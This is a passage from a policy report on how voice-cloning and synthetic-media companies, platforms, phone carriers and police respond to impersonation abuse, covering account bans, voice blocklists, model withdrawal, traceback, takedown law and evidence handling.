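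Some links between accounts are much stronger than others. Two accounts that use the same stolen card and upload the same recording almost certainly belong to the same person or group, and a company can freeze both. If they share only an internet address, they may belong to strangers in the same office, so the company should only watch the second account until it has better evidence. Voice companies could also warn each other about a recording or script that a banned user is likely to try elsewhere, without naming the user.

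### Blocking a voice

Disabling a voice clone does little if the user can upload the same recording to another account. The company therefore also has to block the voice by comparing new uploads with it.

ElevenLabs introduced its wider list, "no-go voices", after the New Hampshire robocall. The list originally covered candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with those in the United States and Britain. Reporters soon found that it did not work reliably. *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*, a 2024 investigation by 404 Media, describes how they obtained a clone of Biden's voice, although ElevenLabs' new policy prohibited cloning politicians running for office. The same method worked for celebrities, including Taylor Swift. Access to voice cloning cost $1 a month at the introductory price.

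The test showed that a determined user could get past an early version of the list, but it did not measure how many people did. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* reports that the company has since expanded the list, and that it monitors users who try to generate blocked voices and takes action against them. The monitoring is an important improvement because a failed attempt to clone a candidate's voice may be the only warning before the user tries another method.

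ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) says the company updates the list in response to current events, user reports and outside intelligence, including before new elections. It gives no figures for how often the check misses a protected person or wrongly blocks someone else. ElevenLabs acknowledges on its safety page that its safeguards in general make both kinds of mistake. Regular tests by outsiders would show whether the list has improved since 404 Media's investigation.

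A company could let any victim of impersonation, famous or not, join its list of blocked voices, but it would need a sample of the person's voice to recognise future clones. Many victims will hesitate to give a recording to the company whose tool was used to impersonate them, so joining should be voluntary and the company should use the sample only for blocking. It also needs a way to verify and exempt the real speaker, who may want a synthetic version of their own voice for work or because of illness.

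### Restricting a feature

ElevenLabs faced its first public abuse crisis within weeks of launching a test version of its service. On Sunday 29 January 2023, users of the message board 4chan posted clips of celebrities appearing to make racist and violent remarks. Vice reported that the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" the next day. It was considering requiring payment details or full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand.

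ElevenLabs chose to require payment, the least demanding of the three options. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, it limited cloning to paying customers because free, anonymous accounts had made the malicious clips. Free users kept access to the ready-made voices, so people who only wanted an audiobook narrator were unaffected. The company also promised to ban offenders, refund affected accounts and release a detection tool the following week. TweakTown adds that paying users would face limits on how much text they could convert.

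ElevenLabs acted quickly and conceded that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse". It had also suggested making users read a sample text aloud instead of uploading any recording they liked. That would have addressed the main problem, that people could clone someone else's voice without permission. A year later, a paying user could still clone Biden's voice, and in 2025 Consumer Reports' researchers could still clone a colleague's. ElevenLabs now says its voice CAPTCHA compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script.

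Payment details help the company identify an offender. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated media, argued in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) that even the ability to trace creators would not mitigate the harm. He is right about the first clip, which has already deceived people by the time anyone traces it, but tracing can still prevent a second one if the company uses it to find and freeze the user's other accounts.

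After the Venezuelan videos, Synthesia went further. It banned all content in the style of a news report, added a watermark, and reviewed each video more strictly. It also let moderators see a customer's earlier rejected requests, so they could recognise someone who kept rewording the same propaganda. The ban on news-style content was easy to enforce, but it also affected legitimate newsrooms and charities.

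In October 2024 Synthesia adopted a more precise rule, announced in Voica's (2024) *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*. Only verified enterprise customers could make political content, they could only use an avatar based on a consenting person from their own side, and the company would review all such content. This protects the actors behind the stock avatars. Digital Watch's *London-based company faces scrutiny for AI models misused in propaganda campaigns* reports that two of them, Mark Torres and Connor Yeates, learned from journalists that their likenesses had appeared in propaganda for Burkina Faso's leader. The videos kept spreading on platforms such as Facebook after Synthesia banned the accounts.

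Verification does not guarantee good behaviour, however. Synthesia already claimed to screen its clients when the Venezuelan one got through, and a government can easily pass an identity check. In *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, Synthesia reports that its systems did better in a later test by Risky Business Solutions, catching every attempt to make polarising news-style videos or promotions for dubious cryptocurrencies. It also banned accounts that tried to create bullying or harassing content, and kept their money. This is the company's own summary of the test, but withholding refunds is sensible, because a refund would let an offender keep trying for free.

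OpenAI's changes to Sora in October 2025 were narrower. On 16 October, 16 days after launching the Sora 2 video app, it announced with the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. that it had paused videos of King at the estate's request, after some users made disrespectful ones. Four days later, it announced stronger safeguards in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, after users had generated Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. Both complainants had lawyers, agents or a union behind them. A private individual would have had much less influence, so these cases do not show how quickly OpenAI responds to ordinary requests.

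xAI's restrictions on its Grok chatbot in January 2026 concerned sexualised images of real people, but they are a useful precedent for speed and scope. On 9 January the company limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that it would prevent Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this time the restriction covered paying users too. Like ElevenLabs, xAI began with payment and then had to restrict the harmful function itself. The five days between the two announcements also show that a company can change a widely used feature within a week. Before announcing such a change, it should test the website, the app and the programming interface separately.

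### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early examples: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers depended on either, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

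Withdrawing a new model makes sense for a voice company when the model has a fault that the company can't fix while the service runs, such as a consent check that fails for every user. If the company can disable cloning and leave the stock voices available, it should do that before withdrawing the model, because most narration and translation work can then continue. If it does withdraw the model, it can often return customers to the previous version, if that version doesn't have the same fault. An allowlist could keep the service available to patients who use it to speak.

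### Compelling or cutting off a reseller

When the offender is a reseller's customer, the developer needs the reseller's help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the reseller may have to carry out identity checks and share data. They also recommend that contracts expressly permit deployment corrections. Otherwise, a reseller could treat an emergency suspension as a breach of contract.

A developer can then increase the pressure in steps.

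1. If the reseller attaches a code for each end user, as Speechify allows, block that code and tell the reseller why.
2. If it does not, send the reseller the time of the request and enough detail to find it. Require it to preserve its records and suspend the customer by a stated deadline, which should be within an hour for a live fraud.
3. If the deadline passes, disable cloning for that reseller or cap its requests, while leaving its stock voices running.
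4. If the abuse continues, disable the credential through which it arrives. ElevenLabs' terms for its programming interface already allow this.
5. If the reseller repeatedly ignores requests or conceals its customers, end the contract.

A cap can slow a scam operation but can't stop a robocall that needs only one recording. Step 3 works only if the developer can control cloning separately for each reseller, so engineers have to build that control before an incident.

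A reseller with thousands of honest customers should have a backup supplier, especially if any of those customers use the service for medical or emergency communication. The developer has leverage over a reseller that depends on it, but less if the reseller is one of its largest sources of income. The sales team should therefore not decide whether to suspend the reseller. If the offender reappears through a different reseller, the developer needs to block the voice or script across its whole service.

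Disabling a reseller's online credential may not stop a copy of the model that runs on the reseller's own equipment. The developer can require the software to renew its permission regularly, so that it stops working after a suspension. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the contract and, if the reseller ignores it, on a court.

### VibeVoice and the limits of withdrawing open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because developers can't enforce most of these restrictions on them, though Microsoft has tried to withdraw one.

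On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS under the very permissive open-source MIT licence. The tool could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers and clone each voice from a sample. In a notice dated 5 September on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. The notice does not describe the misuse. The project's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, calls it "widespread", which sounds more serious than the "instances" in the notice.

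Microsoft's VibeVoice model had been public for about ten days before it was removed, long enough for others to save it. vibevoice-community (2025), a group of volunteers, says it made its backup on 4 September in response to the removal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later copy, gives the removal date as 5 September. Both dates can be right if, as the volunteers' log records, Microsoft took down the whole project by 4 September and restored the page without the code the next day.

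At first, Microsoft presented the withdrawal as temporary. An earlier version of its notice, which survives in a copy of the project page, said that the project would stay disabled until the company was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition because other people already had the files. The current version says that Microsoft has removed the code.

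The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft disabled the larger model, but the smaller model's weights were still on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page in August 2026. The volunteers' copy supplies the missing code and can clone voices with either model. The volunteers have also added fine-tuning, which lets users train the model further on a new voice. In December 2025 a Hugging Face account named vibevoice offered copies of both models, with download counts of about 25,400 for the larger and 21,700 for the smaller.

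Microsoft could ask hosts to delete such copies, but it mentions no such request in its notices. In *VibeVoice 7B*, another uploader, LeeAeron, argues that the MIT licence permits redistribution and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. The argument is strong, because the licence allows copying and gives Microsoft no right of recall. Microsoft states in its description of the model that it has not licensed the model for impersonation without consent, but that is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence's broad permission. A host can remove a model under its own rules, whatever the licence allows. But Microsoft would have trouble persuading a host to delete copies of the smaller model while Microsoft itself continues to publish the original.

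Microsoft's most effective step was to release a safer model later. On 3 December 2025 it published a smaller model that starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds. That speed would suit a live phone scam, so the company left out the acoustic tokenizer, the component that converts a recording into the form the model needs to imitate it. Users can choose only from voices Microsoft supplies and must contact the company for any other. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* page also describes a spoken disclaimer in every file and a hidden watermark.

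Leaving out the component needed for voice cloning is a much stronger safeguard than forbidding its use. The volunteers who had restored the older model's code wrote that cloning was "not supported for now" in the newer model, and AEmotion Studio reports that users can't generate additional voices. Someone may eventually build a replacement, but that takes more skill than ignoring a usage policy. The newer, safer model was also popular. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection listed about 649,000 downloads for it and 35,100 for the older model, although the second figure leaves out copies hosted elsewhere.

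Some safeguards make little sense once people run a model themselves. In its description of the original release, reproduced on LeeAeron's page, Microsoft promised to log requests in scrambled form and look for patterns of abuse, but it can do that only for requests that reach its own servers. AEmotion Studio claims that this logging and the other protections are "baked into the released weights", which cannot be true of the logging. The description of the December model no longer mentions the logging.

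A developer that has lost control of a model can still help people recognise clips made with it. It knows which versions it released, so it can publish a detector and reference clips for each. These can help even when a user has removed the watermark, though they may fail once someone has trained the model further. The developer should also warn banks, election officials and the police about what the model can do and how people have misused it. Microsoft's notice gave too little detail for a bank to learn whether its customers faced calls using cloned voices of relatives, fake recordings of executives, or something else.

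## Working with platforms and phone carriers to stop circulation

Suspending an account stops the user from making more clips but doesn't affect those already downloaded. These files play without a connection to the developer's servers, and each repost creates another copy, which is why the Burkina Faso videos outlasted Synthesia's bans. To stop a clip from circulating, a developer mostly depends on companies it doesn't control.

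### What the developer can remove itself

Many voice and video services also publish what their users make. They may give each clip a share page, let users offer cloned voices to other customers through a library, or run a public feed of videos. The developer can take down anything in these places within minutes, once it has saved a copy as evidence. It should disable the share page completely, because other websites may have embedded its player. If the impersonator put the cloned voice in a library, the developer also has to remove it from the accounts of customers who have already added it.

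Only the platform can remove a copy on a social network. Copies in encrypted messaging groups are even harder to remove, because the company that runs the service can't see them.

A phone call may leave no audio to take down. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine for Lingo Telecom, 9,581 calls carried the fake Biden message on 21 January 2024. The audio was gone when each call ended, except for voicemails and recipients' own recordings. In such cases, carriers can block further calls and help find the caller.

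### What the developer can give to others

Platform moderators will often want to know whether a clip is synthetic. A developer that finds in its logs the request that generated the clip can tell them with more confidence than any outsider. Moderators who ask a general-purpose chatbot instead may get a wrong answer. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

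A developer can also give platforms access to a detector for clips made with its tools. ElevenLabs has claimed 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall for its public classifier on unmodified samples, meaning that 99 percent of the clips it flagged came from ElevenLabs and that it missed a fifth of the company's clips. The precision would be far lower on a platform where few clips come from ElevenLabs. If half the clips in the company's test were its own, a platform that scanned a million clips, 1,000 of them from ElevenLabs, would get 800 correct flags and about 8,100 wrong ones. The classifier is therefore useful for checking a clip that someone has already reported, but a platform should not use it to remove clips automatically.

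The platform may also be able to tell the developer's emergency contact when the first copy appeared, which would narrow the developer's search of its logs. A provisional answer within an hour, clearly labeled as such, is more useful to moderators than a complete one the next day.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

Once a platform decides to act on a clip, it has to find the copies. Exact fingerprints, also called cryptographic hashes, are very quick to check and almost never match the wrong file. But they don't match edited copies, because changing anything in a file flips about half the bits in its hash. Platforms also compress uploads, so even an unedited copy may not match the developer's original.

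A perceptual, or acoustic, fingerprint describes the sound instead of the file. In one common design, software cuts the audio into very short overlapping frames and measures the energy in 33 frequency bands. For each of the 32 pairs of neighbouring bands, it records whether the difference in energy rose or fell since the previous frame. About three seconds of audio gives 256 frames and 8,192 bits. Unrelated recordings differ in roughly half their bits, while a compressed copy might differ in 10 percent, so a platform that treats anything below 35 percent as a match would catch the copy.

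Users can still defeat this method by changing the speed or adding loud music. A new clip generated from the same script probably won't match either, because its timing will differ. The method also finds copies that a platform should leave alone, such as a news report that plays the clip to explain that it is fake. Platforms should therefore send each match to a reviewer unless the whole upload is nearly identical to one that a reviewer has already judged.

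When the clip is already public, the developer can send it to the platform, which can compute its own fingerprint. Fingerprints from the developer are more useful for clips that have not yet surfaced. If the suspended account made six versions of a message and only one has appeared, the developer can send fingerprints of the other five without handing over a customer's audio.

### Removal procedures and whom they bind

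No general procedure exists for removing a cloned voice. The developer has to work with laws that cover particular services or kinds of material.

| Procedure | Who must act | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host users' material | Content that is illegal under EU or national law | "Timely", with no fixed number of hours |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones | 48 hours after a valid request |
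| US robocall traceback | Phone carriers | Suspected illegal calls | 24 hours for each carrier, not counting weekends |

Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they believe is illegal. The notice must explain why and give the exact web address. The service must then decide on the notice and tell the sender its decision. Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. Trusted flaggers must be independent of online platforms, so a developer that runs its own public feed may not qualify, but a fraud-prevention charity could.

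A developer can use this procedure to notify a social network about a clip, and it can also receive notices about its own share pages. ElevenLabs, for example, provides a form for such notices. The main limitation is that the act does not itself define what is illegal. A clip used to steal money is clearly illegal, but a false clip of a politician may be lawful in some countries. If the clip is lawful, the platform can remove it only under its own rules.

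The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a much firmer deadline. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the act's removal rules on 19 May 2026, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. But the act covers only intimate images, so it does not help when a scammer copies a relative's voice or a fake clip shows a candidate withdrawing from a race. The NO FAKES bill would create a takedown scheme for voices and likenesses generally. Even for intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to find copies is narrow. Inside Privacy describes it as covering "identical copies", so a platform that searched only for exact matches could miss a cropped one.

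### How carriers trace a call

US carriers have a faster procedure for finding the source of a call. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, began as a voluntary effort. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the FCC to register a single body for this work. Bercu (2025), the group's director, told a House committee that this turned the project into a formal partnership with government. Before that, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each carrier. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes the current process.

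1. A credible source submits a suspicious call. The source may be a carrier, an enforcement agency, a company whose name the callers are misusing, or an app that collects voicemails from its users.
2. The group's staff check that the call appears fraudulent, abusive or unlawful.
3. The group asks the recipient's carrier which company passed it the call.
4. It asks that company the same question and continues until it reaches the carrier where the call started or a company that can't or won't answer.
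5. It may refer the case to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general.

Carriers reveal very little when they help trace a call. The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* reduces the process to one question, "Who handed this call to you?", and notes that carriers do not share the call's content.

In the Biden case, the tracebacks led to Lingo and its customer, Life Corporation. Lingo suspended Life after learning of the investigation, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024). The FCC traced the calls further back to Steve Kramer using details from the companies themselves. He had hired a company called Voice Broadcasting, which used Life's equipment. Lingo had given the calls its highest level of assurance that the caller was entitled to use the number displayed, based only on a one-page form that Life had completed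 in 2021. Like the box that Consumer Reports' researchers ticked to clone a colleague's voice, the form relied on the customer's word.

According to USTelecom's *For Providers*, a page from around early 2024, a traceback takes about three days on average, and each carrier takes an average of less than 12 hours to respond. These figures are consistent because the average call in 2023 passed through 5.9 steps. Many carriers answered within 30 minutes, and some answered automatically within seconds, so the slower carriers account for most of the delay.

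The Industry Traceback Group (2025) told the FCC that it traced 3,606 suspected robocalls and 1,408 live scam calls in 2024. The originating carrier warned or cut off the caller in 69 percent of completed tracebacks, down from 84 percent a year earlier. That figure combines warnings with disconnections, so it doesn't show how many callers lost service. Seventy-seven carriers each failed to answer at least three requests.

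Sanctions are much slower than tracebacks. SK Teleco, a small carrier, ignored 16 traceback requests between 31 March and 11 April 2025 and later blamed a spam filter. According to the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026), the agency sent the company a formal notice in December 2025 and in June 2026, 14 months after the missed requests, ordered other carriers to stop accepting its calls. Repeated tracebacks do not necessarily change a carrier's behaviour. The State AG Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, counted at least 630 traceback notices to Lingo since January 2019 and wrote that suspicious traffic had apparently continued. Even a careful large carrier will receive some notices, but Lingo received about 100 a year.

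Blocking can work quickly when every carrier takes part. Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, reports that illegal car-warranty calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours of FCC letters and an order directing all US carriers to act. Rupy helped develop the traceback group and also represented Lingo before the FCC in the Biden case, so he is not a neutral witness. The order was also a stronger measure than a traceback.

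### Whether AI providers could copy it

Traceback would suit the chain between a developer and its resellers. A developer that finds a clip in its logs can ask the reseller which customer sent the request, and that customer may be another business with users of its own. A 24-hour limit at each step, a shared portal and a record of who failed to answer would improve on ElevenLabs's current reseller contracts, which allow it to inspect a reseller only after ten business days' notice.

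The earlier part of the search is much harder to copy for audio files. The recipient's carrier always knows which company handed it a call, so investigators know where to begin. An audio file has no such trail, so investigators would have to ask every developer whether its tool made the clip, and some could give only a probability. If someone made the clip with an open-weights model on their own computer, no developer could answer.

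Enforcement against voice companies would also be weaker. The FCC's order is a serious threat because a carrier that loses access to other carriers can't complete its calls. A voice company that ignored requests could keep selling audio, because its customers can upload files anywhere. Cloud hosts and payment companies could apply similar pressure, but no US regulator can force all of them to.

AI companies would also need legal permission to exchange information about customers. According to the traceback group's workshop page, this protection is the step that countries "most often missed". Rupy supports a bill that would give carriers immunity for sharing traceback results, which suggests that carriers still do not feel fully protected. A sensible first version of traceback for AI would therefore cover only developers and their resellers, who would share the identity of the next business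 in the chain. Police would still need legal process to get the end user's name.

### Sharing signals between companies

Some AI developers have joined wider efforts to share evidence of scams. OpenAI became a foundation member of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) in December 2025 (GASA, *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member*, 2025). GASA helped Google found the Global Signal Exchange (Storey and Zebarjadi, *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud*), but OpenAI's membership of GASA does not show that it sends data to the exchange. According to Grant's *Global Scam Reporting Platform Launches with OpenAI Support* (2026), OpenAI also supported a scam-reporting platform that opened in March 2026.

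Google has also announced an industry accord whose members promise to share threat intelligence. The members Google names include Adobe, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no specialist voice-cloning company.

The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists several exchanges, including one that flags cryptocurrency wallets, one that handles malicious web domains, and Meta's FIRE, which swaps fraud signals with banks, retailers and telecoms companies. Voice companies could contribute fingerprints of scam recordings and the phone numbers that appear in scam scripts, and banks could contribute the time and number of a suspicious call. In June 2025, Bercu (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the traceback group was already piloting something similar with several major banks and carriers. The pilot detects callers who display a bank's number, traces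 them and looks for other potential victims.

### Avoiding wrongful removal

Faster removal also makes mistakes spread faster. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, October 2026) reported that US candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads. A candidate who wants an ad removed may ask the developer to confirm that it is synthetic. A truthful answer doesn't settle whether the ad is deceptive, since an openly labelled parody is synthetic too. The developer should report what it knows about the clip's origin and leave the decision on removal to the platform.

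Authentic recordings need more protection from mistaken removal. A politician recorded saying something damaging has a reason to call the recording fake, and a classifier's score can't prove that it is. If nobody can show that a recording is synthetic, labeling it as disputed is usually better than removing it, because removal may deny voters real evidence. A developer that discovers it wrongly confirmed a clip as fake must correct the error with every company it told. It must also withdraw the clip's fingerprint, or platforms may keep removing the recording automatically.

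People whose posts are removed by a platform need to be told why and given a way to appeal. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons. ElevenLabs has given EU users six months to appeal, and they can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. Six months is generous for an ordinary dispute, but a long appeal window doesn't help a satirist whose video is removed two days before a vote, so election cases need a reviewer who can restore a post within hours.

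The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a poor model on this point. It protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and does not require them to offer an appeal, so removing a doubtful image is always the safer choice for the company. That may be tolerable for intimate images, but it would be dangerous for political speech. Traceback has a better safeguard. The Industry Traceback Group's *ITG Update* says carriers will get more information on why the group suspects a call and can dispute a traceback with their own evidence. A shared list of fingerprints should likewise record who added each one and why.

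### The first 24 hours of a clip before an election

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, withdrawing and announcing that the vote was cancelled. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the UK's Electoral Commission is building a system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting.

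Suppose a similar clip with a cloned voice appears on the Sunday evening before a Tuesday vote, and automated calls play the same audio. Election officials report it to the developer at 7 pm. No law sets the times below, but a company with staff on duty could meet them.

| Time | The developer | Platforms, carriers and officials |
|---|---|---|
| 7:15 pm | Preserves the relevant records and starts searching its logs | Officials send the earliest copy, its web address and a recording of a call |
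| 8 pm | Asks resellers to search, freezes any matching account and disables share pages | Platforms stop recommending the clip; officials confirm with the candidate that it is false and request a traceback |
| 10 pm | Gives platforms its first finding and what it searched, after a second person has approved it | Platforms decide under their own rules and start looking for copies |
| 1 am Monday | Sends fingerprints of unreleased versions and blocks the script and voice | Reviewers separate deceptive copies from news reports and parody |
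| 7 am | Hands over to a rested team and chases resellers that have not replied | Platforms rule on urgent appeals; officials check whether the calls have resumed |
| 7 pm | Confirms or corrects its first finding, and keeps someone on duty until the polls close | Platforms restore posts they removed by mistake and watch for edited copies |

Platforms can act before the developer reports its finding. Once officials confirm that the candidate is still running and the vote is going ahead, platforms know the clip is false, whether a machine or a human mimic produced it. Many platforms' rules already forbid false voting information.

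The traceback is the part least likely to finish in time. The FCC counts only Monday to Friday as business days, and business hours start at 8 am. If officials send a request on Sunday evening, the response period would start on Monday morning, and the first carrier in the chain could wait until 8 am on Tuesday to answer, when many polling stations are already open. Officials should still send the request on Sunday, because many carriers reply within half an hour.

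## Evidence, police and the people impersonated

Within weeks, routine deletion may destroy the records of who made a clip. OpenAI (2026) warns in its policy on government requests that it may not keep records unless an agency asks it to. A company should therefore copy its records of who made a clip without waiting for the police to ask.

### Preserving records

The company's copy of the evidence should include the account and payment details, the uploaded voice sample, the script and the finished audio. It should also record the model version and settings, because an expert testing whether the model made the clip will need comparison clips from the same version. Moderators' notes should be included too, since a defence lawyer will want to know why the company picked out this customer.

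The employee who copies the files should compute an exact fingerprint of each one. If the fingerprint still matches a year later, the file has not changed. A log, which lawyers call a chain of custody, should list everyone who opens or copies the files, with the time and the reason. A gap in the log lets the defence argue that someone tampered with the audio, though it may not make the evidence worthless.

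Because the files contain victims' voices, only a few investigators should have access, and nobody who trains models or manages the customer's contract.

The company should also set a deletion date for its emergency copies, or they will become a permanent archive of people who were never charged. A reasonable default is 180 days, because that is the longest OpenAI promises to preserve data at the request of US police. The company can extend this for a stated reason, such as an open investigation, and serious cases will need an extension. If New Hampshire investigators had sent a preservation request on 22 January 2024, the day after the Biden robocalls, the first 90 days would have ended on 21 April, before prosecutors charged Steve Kramer. Even with an extension, the request would have expired 11 months before the trial.

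### How US police obtain the records

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, governs how investigators get customers' data from email and storage providers. Investigators must provide more justification to get more private data.

| Legal tool | Who approves it | What it could obtain from a voice company |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | The agency itself | Nothing yet, but the company must keep existing records for 90 days, and 90 more on request |
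| Subpoena | Often a prosecutor or the agency | The customer's name, contact and payment details, and login times |
| Court order | A judge, given specific facts that show relevance | Other account records, such as a list of requests without their text |
| Search warrant | A judge, given probable cause | The voice sample, script and audio |
| Emergency request | The company, which may refuse | Data needed to prevent death or serious physical injury |

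OpenAI applies much the same rules to its own services. It gives police content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Its *Government requests for user data* defines content as text or files "input or output" by the user. By that definition, a detective with only a subpoena could learn who paid for a voice account but could not hear what the customer made with it.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account data, 62 of 75 requests for content, and only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 account data requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, about two to three times as many of each as in the previous six months. ElevenLabs received only five government information requests in 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which is not always reliable. If the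 figure is right, one reason may be that police rarely know which voice company to ask.

It is unclear whether the 1986 act covers AI services. It applies to services that let people send and receive communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. Someone who turns text into speech is not yet sending anyone a message, so a voice generator fits the first category poorly. It fits the second better, but the act protects content in that category only if the provider has no right to use it for other services. If a company's terms let it train models on customers' recordings, those recordings may not be protected.

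Whether the act applies matters most when a company wants to volunteer information. If it does, the company can't give content to the police without an order unless an exception covers the case, such as an emergency or the user's consent. If it doesn't, the limits come mainly from state law and the company's own privacy promises. Until courts settle the question, a voice company should behave as though the act applies, because it can't undo a disclosure, and police can come back with a warrant if it refuses.

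Police who have only a recording face another obstacle, because OpenAI requires requests to identify the account "unambiguously". Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, discusses a warrant for ChatGPT prompts that was limited to one user, and considers what would happen if a warrant named no account. It is unclear how far back OpenAI could search for a prompt, or how hard that would be. Voice companies would usually face requests that name no account. To find whoever generated a sentence, a company has to search the scripts of customers whom nobody suspects. The search is easier to justify if the sentence is long and distinctive, the date range is narrow, and police receive only the matching account. A warrant for everyone who cloned a certain politician's voice would also expose satirists.

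The company must also check that a police request for data is real, since a scammer who poses as a sheriff can also pose as a detective to get data. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* page asks for the agency's address, an official email address, a named contact and documents such as a warrant. OpenAI accepts requests only through a dedicated portal.

### Limits in Europe

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Irish police need an order authorised by a judge, except in an emergency. OpenAI tells other forces to use government-to-government channels, which can take months, though it sometimes accepts foreign orders directly. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to certain providers in another, normally with a ten-day deadline. It covers communication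 services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so it is unclear, as in the United States, whether voice generators fall within the definition. ElevenLabs has directed non-emergency requests from EU police to its Polish subsidiary.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for each disclosure and forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Reporting a suspected crime can be a legitimate ground, but sending police a customer's whole history because one clip looked suspicious would be much harder to defend.

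The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. That could include a ransom threat on a voice company's share page, but not an ordinary fraud.

### When to refer a customer without an order

Where no such duty exists, the company has to choose its own threshold for referring cases to police. The lowest is any suspected crime, which ElevenLabs appears to adopt on its safety page. Moderators then don't have to judge how serious a crime is, and police may recognise a $500 scam as one of fifty related scams. But this threshold also produces the most false accusations. In the earlier illustration of account-level checks, the system flagged about 115 innocent accounts along with 10 fraudulent ones. Referring them all would mean reporting crime writers and fraud-awareness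 trainers to police. A low threshold also gives the company a reason to read more of what customers write, and a novelist who wants to record a ransom scene might reasonably avoid the service.

A threshold of serious harm would cover large frauds and attempts to mislead voters, but not minor offences. Deciding what counts as serious is difficult because a loss of $5,000 may be trivial to a company but may be a pensioner's entire savings. Written criteria, such as the number of targets and how vulnerable they are, would make decisions more consistent.

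Requiring imminent harm protects privacy best and results in the fewest mistaken referrals. It also matches the emergency exception in US law. But it excludes nearly all fraud, and it can miss a violent person who hasn't yet revealed a plan.

### The Tumbler Ridge precedent

OpenAI's decision not to report a user to the police became a national dispute in Canada. The company's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's vice president O'Leary (2026) later told Canada's AI minister. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

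The ban had not kept her off the service. OpenAI discovered a second account only after her name became public, although it had a system for detecting banned users who return.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, described a looser test under which OpenAI can refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The letter dates some of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed part of its test before the shooting. The company also promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also apply the new test to users it had already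 flagged, but that the company did not confirm this to BetaKit.

The formal standard changed less than this suggests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes it as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers need less explicit evidence to conclude that such a risk exists. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. It is therefore impossible to tell whether referrals rose, or how many concerned a real threat.

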